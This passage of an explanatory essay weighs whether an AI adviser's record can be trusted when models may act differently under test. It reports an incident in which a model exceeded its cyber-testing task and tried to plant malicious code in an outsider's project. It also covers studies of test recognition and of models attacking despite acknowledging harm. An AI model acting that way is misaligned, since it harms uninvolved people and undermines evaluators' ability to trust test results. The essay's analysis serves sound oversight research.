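The best recent evidence about whether AI models behave differently when tested comes from an accident in July 2026. UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to insert malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

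In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that offered a similar temptation. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and the newer Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as intended). Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

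Suspicion can also distort results in the other direction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the final stage in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It may behave better when it believes real people are involved.

Two models can get the same perfect score for different reasons. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever attempted the final stage, but Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly mentioned that the attack was harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's mostly mentioned practical obstacles. A novice who saw only that neither model made an attempt would not know that GPT-5.5 might do worse where the obstacles were smaller.

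The researchers also replayed the original incident in simulation, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. Mythos 5 increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run they observed when they let it continue its task. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. Good answers to questions about harm are therefore weak evidence of how a model will act when pursuing a goal.

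None of this shows that the models, like Sobel's opponent, were waiting for a large decision. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's reasoning was probably biased towards finishing its task, though they say this is hard to establish. All their scenarios were cybersecurity exercises, so the results may be weak evidence of how a model would advise a health ministry. But they undermine the assumption that a model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks the situation is a test.

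The same problem affects a developer's own case for safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its models, based partly on experience with earlier ones. It lists as a limitation that models might recognize tests without anyone noticing. The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

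Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was not an independent investigation of the models. Its main reason for reassurance was the models' lack of capability, which makes a model safer only while it lasts. That reason does not apply to the ministry's adviser, which is a problem because it is more capable than the people overseeing it.

### What a novice can still do

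The most cautious response is to trust the adviser only on the kinds of decision its record covers. The ministry could keep using it for drug orders and spraying plans, and treat its advice on the gene drive as a suggestion for others to investigate. This avoids the largest errors that come from assuming a good record on one kind of decision carries over to another. But the ministry gives up the adviser's help where the adviser's superior knowledge might be most valuable, and it still has to judge which new decisions are of the same kind as those in the record.

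The ministry could extend the record by raising the stakes in steps. In the small example above, an opponent who lies when the stake is s gains s, while one who tells the truth then and lies at the next stake, r, gains r − s. The opponent gains more by waiting only if r is more than 2s. If each stake is less than twice the one before, an opponent does best to lie at the first step, where a lie does the least damage. With increases of 50%, the ministry would reach a decision 1,000 times as large as its first in 18 steps.

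Each step has to produce a visible outcome before the next one begins. For the mosquitoes, the steps might run from a sealed cage to a small island and then a larger one. Ecological effects can take years to appear, so 18 steps could last a century. An opponent who cares only about the final release would wait for it, however small the steps were. An honest adviser's mistake might also appear only at full scale, for example if the mosquitoes' predators can find other food on an island but not across a continent.

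Without a full trial, the ministry can still ask the adviser for intermediate predictions that it can check. The most useful predictions would probably fail if the release were dangerous. Suppose the adviser predicts that most mosquitoes in a cage will carry the gene within a year. If this outcome is 90% likely when the release is safe and 80% likely when it is dangerous, a correct prediction multiplies the odds that the release is safe by only 9/8. A prediction about bird numbers on an island might be 90% likely to come true if the release is safe and 10% likely if it is dangerous, so its success would multiply the odds by nine. But the ministry may have to rely on the adviser to tell it which predictions are useful.

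Correct predictions about single steps do not guarantee a safe plan. Zhao and colleagues tested an agent's next action in an isolated copy of the environment and gave the agent accurate information about the result, but it still broke safety rules later in the task. They also describe an agent that received a forecast of no risk and went ahead without further checks. A minister who has just seen five predictions come true could easily skip further checks too.

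The ministry can also prefer options that it can reverse. Suppose the gene drive is worth 100 if it goes well and −5,000 if it goes badly, while releasing sterile males, which the ministry can stop at any time, is worth a certain 60. The gene drive is the better choice only if

100(1 − p) − 5,000p > 60,

which requires a chance of disaster, p, below about 0.8%. The adviser's 1,000 good decisions, with their limit of 0.3%, would seem to be enough, but only if decisions about drugs and spraying resembled this one. The reversible option lets the ministry avoid relying on that assumption. Its weakness is that delay can be irreversible too, because people who die of malaria while the ministry waits will not come back. The ministry may also need expert help to know what it can reverse.

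Finally, the ministry can combine the record with other evidence, such as the opinions of rival advisers, outside tests and human ecologists' criticism of the plan. If three advisers each have a 5% chance of missing a fatal flaw and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only once in 8,000 cases. But if there is a 2% chance that their shared training data leaves all three unable to detect the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is at least 2%, or 160 times as high. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to voting programs, and the ministry has no good way to measure how much the advisers' errors overlap.

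Guerrero suggests giving experts a stake in the outcome. He recalls that the officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines' computers for the year 2000 were flying on one of its planes as the new year began. Their safety depended on their own work, and passengers did not have to understand the software to see that. Guerrero notes that such arrangements need an outcome that outsiders can observe. A ministry could make the developer of an AI adviser liable for damage, but the developer might no longer exist by the time a failed gene drive had done its harm. Nobody knows what penalty would matter to the adviser itself.
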